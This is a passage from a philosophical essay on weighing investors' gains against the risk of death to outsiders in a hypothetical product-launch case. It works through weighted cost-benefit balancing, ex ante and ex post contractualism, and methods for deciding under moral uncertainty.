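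The philosopher Ruth Chang replies to such arguments by comparing a large amount of one value with a trivial amount of another. Nearly everyone would spend a dollar to save ten lives, and hardly anyone would spend a country's entire income to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of one death. So people can compare lives with money, even if they cannot rank every pair of options. A firm can represent this uncertainty with a range of multipliers. In the launch case, the firm must wait if every reasonable multiplier lies between 10 and 100. If the range is 2 to 10, the balance does not settle the case, and the firm needs a rule for ties. *Edwards* provides one by requiring the firm to show that the precaution costs too much.

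The $10 million figure is also less crude than it sounds, because economists infer such values from what people will pay to reduce small risks, not from what anyone would accept in exchange for dying. If a million people each pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, they spend $10 million for each expected death avoided. But those people are spending their own money on their own safety. In the launch case, outsiders bear the risk while the investors keep the money, so the figure can't be used to work out how much the investors would have to gain for that to be fair.

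### Factors that change one another's weight

Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) argues against the assumption that each morally relevant factor adds or subtracts its own separate amount. Suppose an attacker is about to murder you, and you can survive either by pushing him off a cliff or by not warning him that he is about to step off it. Both seem permissible, so his attack has apparently removed the moral difference between killing him and letting him die.

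The same problem arises if a firm treats the outsiders' lack of consent as a fixed cost. Suppose it sets that cost at $450 million and adds the $99 million value of the 9.9 deaths, for a total of $549 million. This exceeds the investors' loss, so the firm waits. But with the same fixed cost, the firm would also have to reject a launch with a millionth of the danger, even if it saved the investors $400 million. A multiplier of 10 is better because it gives lack of consent less weight as the danger shrinks.

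A multiplier is still too simple if other factors interact. Suppose investors would make $500 million because the firm had lied to the outsiders about the danger. Many people would say that this profit is no reason to launch, rather than a good reason that the lie outweighs. A firm can change the rule to exclude such gains, just as HSE excludes a firm's inability to pay, and it can let the multiplier rise with the risk. With enough exceptions, though, the formula only records judgements already made about particular cases. Kagan's argument leaves weighing possible but shows that a weight may not carry over from one case to another. A multiplier of 10 set for neighbours who never agreed to a danger may be far too high for informed volunteers in a trial.

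### Who chooses the weights

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that courts have no rational standard for weighing values, and so weigh them arbitrarily or by unthinking habit. Companies can also choose weights to suit themselves, as they can with cut-offs. A board can set the multiplier at 5 if it wants to launch or at 6 if it wants to wait, and both numbers lie between HSE's factors for low and high risks to the public.

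Alexy replied that people can give reasons for calling an interference light or serious, as they do for tobacco warnings. They can, but such reasons will not help anyone choose between a multiplier of 5 and one of 6. Consistency with other decisions may help more. HSE suggests looking at the multiplier that others have applied to similar hazards or in the same industry. Outsiders can also work out the multiplier implied by a firm's past decisions. If a firm paid $80 million to prevent one expected death among its own staff, it used a multiplier of at least 8, and it would have to explain why it used only 3 for its neighbours.

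Public weights can also come under pressure. In 2011 a judge in the UK Supreme Court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, reports that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate, given the level of risk. Nail's law firm had lobbied for a substantively identical one. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and to finalise any changes by the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that by late September some of the promised clarifications of how the industry should define risk were over 90 days late.

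If "proportionate" came to mean that costs must not exceed benefits, the balance in the launch case would favour launching now, although the accident would be just as likely and deadly. The UK government makes a serious argument for reform, claiming that excessive caution leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit and that delaying nuclear power harms the climate. But a firm or regulator can count the harm from delay directly, as lives lost by waiting, without giving less weight to the people the product endangers.

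### Investors' gains at full value

The remaining objection is that weighted balancing counts investors' returns against strangers' lives, as though investors had a claim to profit from endangering people. Giving deaths extra weight reduces the importance of the returns but does not remove it, since counting each death ten times has the same effect as counting the money at a tenth of its value.

Defenders of balancing can reply that investors' losses also fall on people, some of whom need the money for a pension or an operation. Ignoring those losses would bring back strict lexical priority. The firm could instead adjust the losses for the investors' wealth, because $5,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. In the Treasury's guidance for British government projects, the weight on a person's gain or loss is the ratio of median income to that person's income, raised to the power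 1.3. If every investor had four times the median income, the $500 million would count as about $82 million, which is less than $99 million, so the firm should wait even with a multiplier of 1.

The adjustment can also work against the outsiders. If the investors had half the median income, their loss would count as about $1.2 billion, and the firm should launch unless the multiplier exceeded 12.

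Weighting losses by wealth also still allows them to be added together across investors. With a multiplier of 10 and no adjustment for wealth, the firm must wait as long as investors stand to lose less than $990 million. Suppose it now signs up another 100,000 investors, who would also lose $5,000 each if it waited. The total loss rises to $1 billion, and the balance favours an immediate launch, even though no investor has more at stake than before and the danger to outsiders is the same.

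## Justifying the risk to each exposed person

Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time, so a firm cannot strengthen its case for launching by signing up more investors.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out two limits on reasonable rejection. A person may object to a principle only because of what it means for someone in her own position, so she cannot add other people's losses to hers. She also cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Besides injury and expense, Scanlon counts a lack of control over one's own body and an inability to rely on other people's assurances as burdens, according to Suikkanen (2019) in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*.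 In the launch case, money figures may therefore understate the complaints of both the outsiders and the investors with a contract.

In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker called Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would require interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football, so Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued however many millions are watching. Adding up the viewers' disappointment would treat them as one person with one enormous grievance. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody there is suffering twice the pain.

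The answer therefore depends on whether one investor's loss of $5,000 gives her a stronger complaint than any outsider has, not on the investors' combined $500 million.

### Before or after the outcome

Contractualists disagree about whether each person's complaint should be based on her prospects (the ex ante reading) or on what eventually happens to her (the ex post reading). On the ex ante reading, she discounts a possible harm by how unlikely it is.

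Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar defend the ex ante reading. Frick relies on an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

| | What it does |
|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Saves every child, but leaves each with one paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Gives each child a separate 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed, and otherwise fails completely |
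| Vaccine 3 | Protects 999,000 children fully, but is certain to fail for 1,000 identified children |

Vaccine 1 is preferable to Vaccine 3 on both readings, because a child who is certain to die under Vaccine 3 has a stronger complaint than a child who will lose the use of a leg under Vaccine 1. The two readings differ on Vaccine 2, under which about 1,000 children will also die.

Frick asks what we would choose for a single child if we cared only about her interests. Rüger assigns a score of 10 to full health, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. Vaccine 1 then gives the child a score of 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected score of 9.99. Vaccine 2 is clearly better for her, and for every other child, since they are all in the same position. Frick concludes that we can justify Vaccine 2 to every child, including those who later die. The ex post reading instead favours Vaccine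 1, because at least one child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint outweighs any complaint about a paralysed leg.

The ex post reading also seems to forbid many ordinary activities. Endörfer discusses 10 million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris, so debris will almost certainly injure somebody. That injury is a greater burden than any passenger's loss of air travel, so the ex post reading would forbid flying. The ex ante reading permits it, because a one-in-a-million risk is a smaller burden than never being able to fly.

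Scanlon defended the ex post reading in 1998 but had changed his mind by 2013, and he credited an earlier version of Frick's article for the change. Rüger and Endörfer both still favour versions of the ex post reading.

### The launch case, person by person

Avoiding each outsider's added risk of about one in a million is worth about $10, while waiting would cost each investor $5,000. A simple ex ante comparison favours launching now by about 500 to 1.

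If the firm had only one investor, the comparison would still allow it to launch to save that person $5,000, although the launch would add 9.9 expected deaths. Such a launch would fail even a cost-benefit analysis that gave safety no extra weight.

Frick has acknowledged a problem of this kind. In one case, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on cutting 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, even though the safety work would save two lives on average, because certain death is a stronger complaint than two percentage points of added risk. His theory would still favor Jones if there were 1,000 other miners and the safety work would save 20 on average. He thinks this goes too far, so he would let general well-being count as well. Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if its defenders add another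 principle whenever it gives the wrong answer. For the launch, adding such a principle would bring back the totals that contractualism was supposed to exclude.

Ex post, an outsider killed in the accident would have lost her life to spare each investor a $5,000 loss, and no investor could answer her complaint. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, no outsider is killed. Endörfer thinks a possible victim's complaint counts in full only if somebody is nearly certain to be harmed. When harm is less likely than that, ex post contractualists may discount the complaint, though they disagree about how.

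*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes one way to justify a risk to each exposed person. The firm considers whoever would turn out worst off and multiplies that person's harm by the chance that it occurs. Launching now adds 0.00099 to the chance that the worst-off outsider dies, a harm valued at $9,900. This is about twice the $5,000 that each investor stands to lose, so the firm should wait. It could launch if each investor stood to lose $10,000.

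The firm might also be wrong to consider this launch alone, since contractualists test general principles that apply to many similar cases. Suppose firms face the same choice 5,000 times. The chance of at least one accident is over 99% if they all launch early and about 5% if they all wait. A principle that permits early launches is then nearly certain to result in someone's death, and under the ex post reading that person's complaint counts in full.

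Assessing the principle as a whole avoids an awkward result that Steuwer uses against the ex post reading. He imagines a chemical that would save every Californian's little finger but give each a one-in-40-million chance of death. On that reading, a county of 450,000 people may use it, because the chance that anyone there dies is just over 1%. The whole state may not, because the chance is about 63%, although the chemical affects each resident in the same way. However, assessing principles this broadly also brings back the worry about flying, because given enough delayed launches, one will eventually kill someone too.

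### A share in the benefits

Frick's case for Vaccine 2 is persuasive partly because the children who bear the risk also stand to gain from it. Similarly, in James's example, pedestrians accept some danger from ambulances that run red lights because any of them may need one. The outsiders in the launch case gain nothing from the investors' returns, so the firm cannot tell them that it did what was best for each of them.

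A natural fix is to permit a risk only if the people exposed to it also benefit. Morgan-Knapp (2015) proposes in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* that regulators allow a risky but useful activity only when it worsens nobody's overall prospects. Regulators can help firms meet this criterion by imposing strict safety standards or redirecting some of the benefits to people whose prospects would otherwise worsen.

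Investors' returns cannot satisfy the criterion unless the firm shares them with outsiders, for example by paying each one about $10. The product itself might satisfy it more easily, because outsiders can use it. Only the benefit of having the product six months sooner counts, since outsiders will get the rest anyway, but that benefit reaches $10 if the product is worth only about $1.70 a month to each of them.

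The benefit also has to reach each person. Suppose 9 million outsiders would each gain $20 from an early launch, while the other million have no use for the product. The total gain is $180 million, well above the $99 million value of the added danger. But the million non-users would still be worse off, so the firm would have to protect or pay them. Waisman notes in *At Risk with No Benefit* that environmental risks of death tend to fall on people who do not benefit from the activity that causes them, such as someone who breathes a nearby factory's pollution.

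Meeting the criterion may not be enough to justify the launch. Kumar, quoted by Endörfer, says that a principle permitting air travel should also require due care and give anyone injured a claim to compensation. Yunmeng Cai adds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. So a firm whose customers would each gain $20 must still fit an inexpensive shut-off device, even if the customers would accept the product without it.

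### How the number of people matters again

Rüger argues that the ex ante reading again adds up different people's harms, which contractualism was meant to avoid. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages, one in a box of ordinary glass and 25 in boxes of heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary glass box, killing the person inside, or at the heavy glass boxes, permanently disfiguring the 25 people inside. Otherwise he will kill everyone. Suppose a life with the disfigurement scores 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, contractualists agree that you should save her, since nobody else would lose nearly as much.

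Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected score is 9.52 if the villain shoots at the heavy boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box. On the ex ante reading, you should let the person in the weak box die, even though making the boxes opaque has not changed what anyone will suffer.

The result depends on the number of hostages. With the same scores, the ex ante reading would save the person in the weak box if there were 20 hostages and sacrifice that person if there were 22. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", because a larger group improves each member's prospects. He can also say that every hostage would have chosen the same option before knowing who was in the weak box.

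Frick's answer is less convincing in the launch case, because the outsiders would all prefer the firm to wait. Suppose the accident would kill everyone in a town of 10,000. Each resident's added risk would then be worth $9,900, more than an investor's $5,000, and the firm would have to wait. If the same number of victims could come from anywhere in a region of 10 million, each person's added risk would be worth about $10, and the firm would be allowed to launch. It would be allowed to launch whenever the danger zone held more than about 20,000 people. A firm could therefore make a dangerous product easier to justify by spreading the danger over more people, without reducing the number of deaths.

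The ex ante reading might also allow a country to pick a few people at random for painful medical experiments, since each citizen would have a good chance of benefiting and only a tiny chance of being selected. Frick answers with a decomposition test, which requires the people carrying out a policy to justify each voluntary step to everyone when they take it. The experiments fail this test because nobody could justify them to the people already selected. Similarly, a firm that launched a product when the risk to each outsider was one in a million could not rely on that figure after learning that the product threatened a particular town. It would have to justify to the town's residents its decision to keep selling the product.

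Such a firm has a reason to avoid finding out whom it is endangering. Frick would allow it to remain ignorant if finding out were impossible or unreasonably expensive.

### Bad luck and certain death

Steuwer agrees that people's complaints should be based on their prospects, but thinks that not knowing who the victim is should not weaken the complaint. In one of his cases, a government can stop a deadly comet only by causing Bob Johnson to lose a leg or by releasing dust over California. The dust will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, someone with a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but their identity is already fixed, and the dust is certain to kill them. Steuwer would spare that person, even though Bob would lose his leg.

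Steuwer reaches the opposite verdict if a giant roulette wheel picks the victim and its outcome is undetermined until it spins. Everyone then does have an excellent chance of survival, and nobody is doomed from the start. He therefore bases complaints on objective chances, which exist in the world, and not on probabilities that only reflect people's ignorance.

He supports the distinction with a story about a Pacific air base in the Second World War, where aircrew had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. The base could have raised the average chance to 1 in 2 by sending half of them on one-way flights with heavier bomb loads, but it rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the base was right because the plan would have doomed particular people. The writer who told the story could not vouch for its truth.

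In the launch case, his view makes the firm's decision depend on how the accident would happen. Suppose a leak would always settle in the same valley, where 10,000 people live. Each of them faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, whether or not the firm knows their names, so the firm should wait. Suppose instead that the wind on the day would determine which 10,000 people died. If the wind is truly a matter of chance, each outsider faces only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death, and the firm may launch.

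This stops the firm from benefiting by not looking at a map. But much of what engineers call chance is ignorance. A batch of parts, for example, is already sound or defective before the firm sells it. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist, and thinks this doubt makes a moral theory that depends on them much less attractive.

### Counting the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the two readings. He judges principles by how people's lives turn out, as on the ex post reading, but lets people complain about the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still object that Jones put him in danger. If it fires, Smith's complaint covers both the danger and his death. Contractualists allow a person to add up her own burdens, though not other people's.

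Suikkanen uses this to defend Vaccine 2. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 can complain of his death and of the small risk of it. A child under Vaccine 1 can complain of a paralysed leg and of living under a principle that made such an injury very likely. If likely injuries count heavily enough, the Vaccine 1 child's complaint is stronger.

The same argument does not seem to support an early launch. An outsider who dies can complain of her death and of having been exposed to a small risk, while an investor can complain of losing $5,000 and of living under a principle that makes such losses likely. The likelihood of losing $5,000 would have to matter enormously to make the investor's complaint as strong as the outsider's. Suikkanen's view also explains what the firm does wrong in the 999 cases out of 1,000 in which its launch kills nobody.

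He does not specify how heavily risks should count. He claims that some version of contractualism will match the right principles, whatever they are. That may protect the view from counterexamples, but it will not help a board that does not know the right principles.

### What injured outsiders are owed

Endörfer raises another objection to the ex ante reading with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling debris. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate him. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone they injure. Or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance, which is $500,000 multiplied by a one-in-a-million chance, and owe Jeb nothing more.

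Before the accident, both schemes are worth 50 cents to Jeb. If the advance payment were a dollar, it would be the better offer, and on a purely ex ante view he would have no reason to reject it. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already received his dollar.

Defenders of the ex ante view could reply that people are afraid of ending up without help, or that they prefer insurance to a gamble. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger advance payment would make up for either. Defenders could also say that everyone has a duty to aid an injured man. If that duty covers only emergency treatment, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it is worth as much as full compensation, the ex post reading can permit air travel too, and the ex ante reading loses its main advantage.

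Compensation makes the ex post reading much less restrictive. If the airlines fully compensate Jeb for his injury, his remaining burden is smaller than that of people who could never fly, so he cannot reasonably reject a principle that permits flying. Likewise, the firm could launch a product that caused only injuries if it could compensate everyone it hurt. But nobody can compensate the dead, and Endörfer accepts that the ex post reading remains demanding when deaths are nearly certain and no one on the other side has as much to lose. He suggests that people should perhaps stop routing flights over homes if they expect the debris to kill someone.

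A guarantee of compensation is also worth little if the firm can't pay. Suppose the accident in the launch case would injure people instead of killing them, and each injury would require $500,000 in compensation. If each outsider faced a separate risk, the firm could expect about ten injuries, costing $5 million, and could easily pay from the $500 million that the early launch saves. If a single accident would injure 10,000 people, the expected cost would still be $5 million, but an accident would leave the firm owing $5 billion. Unless it had insurance for that amount, most of the victims might receive very little, so the outsiders could reasonably ask to see the policy before the launch.

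### When everyone would die together

Comparing complaints one by one works especially badly for disasters that kill many people together. Three launches could each carry 10 expected deaths among the 10 million outsiders and the same one-in-a-million risk to each of them:

| How the danger falls | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if so | Each outsider's ex ante complaint | Worst-off outsider's ex post complaint, discounted |
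|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately on each outsider | Over 99.99% | About 10 | $10 | About $10 million |
| On 10,000 outsiders at once | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| On all the outsiders at once | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | $10 | $10 |

On the ex ante reading, the three launches are alike, and a $5,000 loss can outweigh the danger in each. The ex post reading, with Steuwer's discounting, gives people strong protection from separate accidents but hardly any from a single accident that would kill everybody.

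Steuwer reaches this result with a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. He argues that if ex post contractualists discount the complaints, they must permit the gas, even though they would forbid a method certain to kill one Californian, and both have one expected death. If they instead add the 40 million small complaints together, they need to explain why the football viewers cannot add theirs together against Jones.

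They might answer that even a tiny risk of death is more serious than missing some football. Steuwer replies that the ex ante view could say this too, which would remove a main reason for preferring the ex post view. He also thinks this answer would give trivial risks too much importance. Suppose you can save only one of two dying people, and saving one means calling an ambulance that puts a passer-by at very slight risk. If tiny risks of death always mattered, you would have to save the other person to spare the passer-by that risk.

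Now suppose a launch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive. Each person's risk would be worth $1,000. After subtracting her own risk of death, an investor would still gain $4,000 from the early launch, so her complaint against waiting would be stronger than anyone's complaint against launching. Because everyone would live or die together, comparing complaints ex ante or, with the same discounting, ex post gives the same result. On this reasoning, the firm could launch for the sake of a single investor, even though the expected number of deaths among the world's 8.2 billion people would be 820,000.

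People could say that $1,000 understates what they stand to lose, because they would lose their children and friends as well as their own lives. Contractualism lets them count these losses, since they are part of each person's own loss. The same losses also make the early launch worse for the investor, who shares the danger. But her complaint against waiting would still be the strongest unless they raised the value of each person's risk above $2,500. Even then, a low enough chance of the same disaster would offset the increase.

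Morgan-Knapp's criterion gives much better protection. To leave nobody worse off, the firm would have to give each person outside the company at least $1,000 in benefits or payments, which comes to more than $8 trillion. Investors who stand to save $500 million cannot pay that. The criterion doesn't involve adding one person's complaint to another's, but the total cost of meeting it rises with the number of people the firm endangers. It also requires the benefits to outweigh the danger in advance, which matters because a promise to compensate people afterwards would be worthless if nobody survived.

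A product that saved enough lives might still give everyone $1,000 of benefit. Under Kumar's theory, people would have another ground for rejecting the launch, because they can object to the kind of conduct a principle permits, regardless of its likely results. Endörfer's example is a principle that would let you point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as you paid for any injury. The stranger could reject this principle even if the payment fully compensated for the injury. People might similarly object to a company's directors gambling with everyone's lives without asking, whatever the odds. However, nobody asks the people under flight paths either, so anyone who makes this objection has to explain why it does not also rule out air travel.

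## Choosing when unsure which rule is right

A board may study every priority rule and still not know which one is right. It might then give each rule some credence, a degree of belief between 0% and 100%. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman deny that these credences should affect the board's choice, because they think what people ought to do doesn't depend on their moral beliefs.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, disagree that only factual doubts matter. They imagine a woman who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience, a factual question, or about what makes something a person, a moral one. If only factual doubts mattered, she might have to find out which kind she had before choosing her dinner, which seems absurd. A board that is unsure whether a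 danger counts as "serious" could be in the same position.

### A limited release

Suppose the firm in the launch case has a third option, a limited release that would cost investors $200 million and carry a 1 in 5,000 chance of the accident. The board gives 40% credence to a lexical rule with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, 35% to balancing with a multiplier of 10, and 25% to plain balancing, which gives safety no extra weight.

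| | Launch now | Limited release | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Loss to investors | None | $200 million | $500 million |
| Lexical rule (40%) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Total cost, weighted balancing (35%) | $1,000 million | $400 million | $510 million |
| Total cost, plain balancing (25%) | $100 million | $220 million | $501 million |

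Limited release is the cheapest option for any multiplier between 2.5 and about 15.8. The lexical rule permits only delay, but it could rank limited release above immediate launch because limited release carries less risk. A stricter version would treat all forbidden options alike. The choice between these versions affects several of the methods.

### Following the most probable theory

The simplest method is to follow whichever theory has the most credence. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996. It is usually called My Favourite Theory, a name Gustafsson notes is disparaging. In the launch case, following it means delaying.

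Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more careful version in 2014. If two theories tie as the most probable, the agent may follow either, unless she has violated it more recently than the other. This stops her from acting on one theory and then undoing that action by following the other. If her favourite theory permits several options, she uses the next most probable theory to choose between them.

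MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that the method ignores most of what the agent believes. They imagine a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, call for a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, from best to worst. Two other theories, with 34% and 31%, both rank conviction last. Under the method, she should convict, although a retrial is best or second best on every theory. In the launch case, limited release is in the same position as the retrial if the lexical rule ranks it above launching now.

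The method also depends on how the agent divides up theories. Suppose the board splits its credence in the lexical rule equally between cut-offs of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, and its credence in weighted balancing equally between multipliers of 8 and 12. Each version gives the same verdict as the original rule, but the two lexical versions now have 20% each and the two weighted versions 17.5% each. Plain balancing, with 25%, becomes the favourite, so by this method the firm should launch now.

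Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as the same only if the agent is certain that she will never face a case where they disagree. By that test, the two cut-offs are different theories, and so are the two multipliers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that, if theories are divided this finely, real people will have very little credence in even their favourite theory. In their example, the agent follows a theory in which she has 2% credence, although 98 similar theories with 1% each all imply that it is wrong about the case.

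Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem. In the launch case that option is delay, which has a 40% chance of being permissible however the board divides the theories. But this method doesn't account for how serious each wrong would be. If an option is slightly wrong under a theory with 51% credence, and the alternative is gravely wrong under a theory with 49%, the method still selects the alternative.

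### Weighing credence against stakes

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. For each option, the board multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence in that theory and adds the results. It chooses the option with the highest total.

People already treat other doubts this way, even doubts about truths that could not have been otherwise. For example, someone who has not worked out the 1,000th digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if that digit is 7. On this view, there is no reason to treat moral doubts differently.

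Suppose the board considers only the two balancing rules and keeps its credences in them in the same proportion, at about 58% for weighted balancing and 42% for plain balancing. The expected costs are then $625 million for launching now, $325 million for limited release and $506 million for delay. Balancing with an average multiplier of 6.25 gives the same costs.

The calculation assumes that a dollar matters equally under both rules and that lives matter more under weighted balancing. But perhaps lives matter equally under both, and money matters less under weighted balancing. Its scores would then be a tenth as large, at 100, 40 and 51. The expected costs would be $100 million, $115 million and about $239 million, so the firm should launch now. Each rule still ranks the options as before, but the method gives a different answer.

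Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues that even if there is no general solution, people can compare theories that share strong enough principles. The two balancing rules have a lot in common, but the board still has to decide whether to hold fixed the value of money or the value of lives. Holding the value of money fixed seems better if the multiplier stands for a special duty not to endanger people, because such a duty gives no reason to care less about investors.

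### When a tiny credence decides everything

The lexical rule is harder to include. One common approach is to give any option it forbids an infinitely negative score. Launching now and limited release then have infinitely negative expected scores even if the board's credence in the lexical rule is one in a billion, so delay scores highest whatever the other rules imply. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

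Jacob Ross suggested either accepting such results or giving fanatical theories no more than an infinitely small credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both responses. Having no credence in a theory means being certain that no evidence could ever support it, and they think absolute prohibitions deserve more respect than that. Accepting the results also fails, because the board should have some tiny credence in a theory on which breaking a promise to investors is infinitely wrong. Delay would then have an infinitely negative score too, so the method could not rank the options.

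Their main reply is that the same problem arises without any moral doubt. If there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, people who maximize expected value should go, whatever else they could be doing. They expect a solution for such cases to work for moral doubt as well, though they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one.

They also suggest changing the scale. All three rules could rate a danger as equally bad, with the lexical rule treating money as infinitely less important. At $10 million a life, the lexical rule would then score launching now at 100, limited release at 20 and delay at 0, since the risk from the delayed launch is below its cut-off. The expected costs across all three rules would be $415 million for launching now, $203 million for limited release and $304 million for delay.

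The authors find the infinite scale more natural, so they would divide credence between the two scales. In the launch case, limited release ranks highest if the board assigns the finite scale more than about 7% of its credence in the balancing rules.

### Tarsney's threshold

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney avoids fanaticism by using stochastic dominance instead of expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. Tarsney thinks nobody should choose a dominated option.

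In his main example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping an absolute promise is the best possible outcome, and breaking one is the worst. If you made no promise, the game would be more fun than painting. Painting dominates going to the game if the chance that you promised is at least 50%. At 49% it doesn't, because going to the game has a 51% chance of an outcome at least as good as attending when you made no promise, while painting has only a 49% chance of an outcome that good. If there is a one-in-three chance that your team will lose, and you would rather paint than watch it lose, the threshold falls to 40%.

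In the launch case, the board has 40% credence that delay is obligatory, so it can still choose limited release. If that credence reached 50%, it would have to wait. If a dollar matters equally under both balancing rules, the board already cannot launch now, because launching does well only if plain balancing is right, which has a 25% chance, while delay has a 40% chance of being obligatory and can never do as badly as launching.

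A threshold near 50% is far too lax for serious wrongs, as Tarsney accepts. A judge should worry about punishing a defendant who has even a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney leaves room for stricter principles, and in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) he argues that dominance itself requires much more when people are uncertain enough about how choiceworthy their options are in other respects. The threshold can then come close to zero. It rises if caution requires a greater sacrifice and falls if the possible wrong is more serious.

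Seth Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central principles of ordinary decision theory should not put deontologists off. Tarsney replies that giving wrongs finite values and averaging them loses most of what made deontology distinctive. The lexical rule faces the same trade-off. On a finite scale, a small chance that the rule is right no longer settles the decision, but enough money for investors could outweigh the danger to the public.

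### Giving each theory an equal say

If moral theories have no common scale, the board can give them one by normalising their scores. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory's best option the same score, and every theory's worst option the same lower score. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that this favours theories that put nearly every option at either extreme. If the scores are normalised across all possible choices, one lie under an absolutist theory could count as much as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony under a utilitarian one.

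One proposal is to equalise the variance of each theory's scores, a measure of how widely they are spread around their average. For each theory, the board subtracts the average from every option's score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. It can then calculate expected choiceworthiness as before. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice. The standard deviation measures how far a theory is from doing that, so equalising it gives equally probable theories the same influence.

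This removes the problem of whether to hold money or lives fixed, because dividing all of a theory's scores by ten makes no difference after normalising. But the board still has to decide how to score the options under the lexical rule. If the board scores limited release halfway between launch and delay, limited release wins by 0.40 to 0.32. If it scores each option only as permitted or forbidden, delay wins by 0.40 to 0.11.

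In the second case, the result also depends on an option the board does not choose. Suppose a regulator bans immediate launch, leaving only delay and limited release. Each rule then gives its preferred option a score of 1 and the other −1. Limited release now wins, because the balancing rules together have 60% of the credence. The ban was meant to make the public safer, but it moves the firm from delay to limited release, which is riskier.

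The authors consider avoiding such reversals by normalising over every conceivable option. They tentatively prefer to use only the available options, partly because nobody could list every conceivable one, but they think others could reasonably disagree.

### Voting

Voting needs only each theory's ranking of the options. In a pairwise vote, each theory gets a share of the votes equal to its credence. Limited release beats delay by 60 to 40, and it beats immediate launch by 75 to 25 if the lexical rule ranks the smaller of two forbidden risks higher. If the lexical rule is left out of the second vote, limited release still wins by 35 to 25.

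Sometimes no option wins every pairwise vote. In one of the paper's examples, a manager has three job candidates, and three moral theories rank them so that B beats C, C beats A and A beats B. This cannot happen with the three rules here if none of them ranks limited release last.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have a further objection to rules that always elect an option that wins every pairwise vote, because gaining credence in a theory can then lead the board to a choice that is worse according to that theory. They prefer the Borda rule, which does not have this defect. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The board multiplies each score by its credence in that theory and adds up the results. Limited release scores 0.7, delay 0.3 and immediate launch −1.

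If the lexical rule treats both forbidden options alike, limited release and delay tie at 0.3. Listing trivial variants of an option can then decide the result. If the board lists two equivalent ways of launching now, such as in the morning and in the afternoon, delay wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If it lists two equivalent ways of waiting instead, limited release wins by 0.5 to 0.3.

The proposed remedy is to give each option a size and divide that size whenever an option splits in two. This restores the tie, but someone has to decide each option's initial size.

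Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, also objects that the Borda rule seems to assign numerical values to options even when a theory only ranks them. In the launch case, the Borda rule treats limited release as exactly halfway between delay and launch under the lexical rule, although the lexical rule only ranks the options and doesn't measure how far apart they are.

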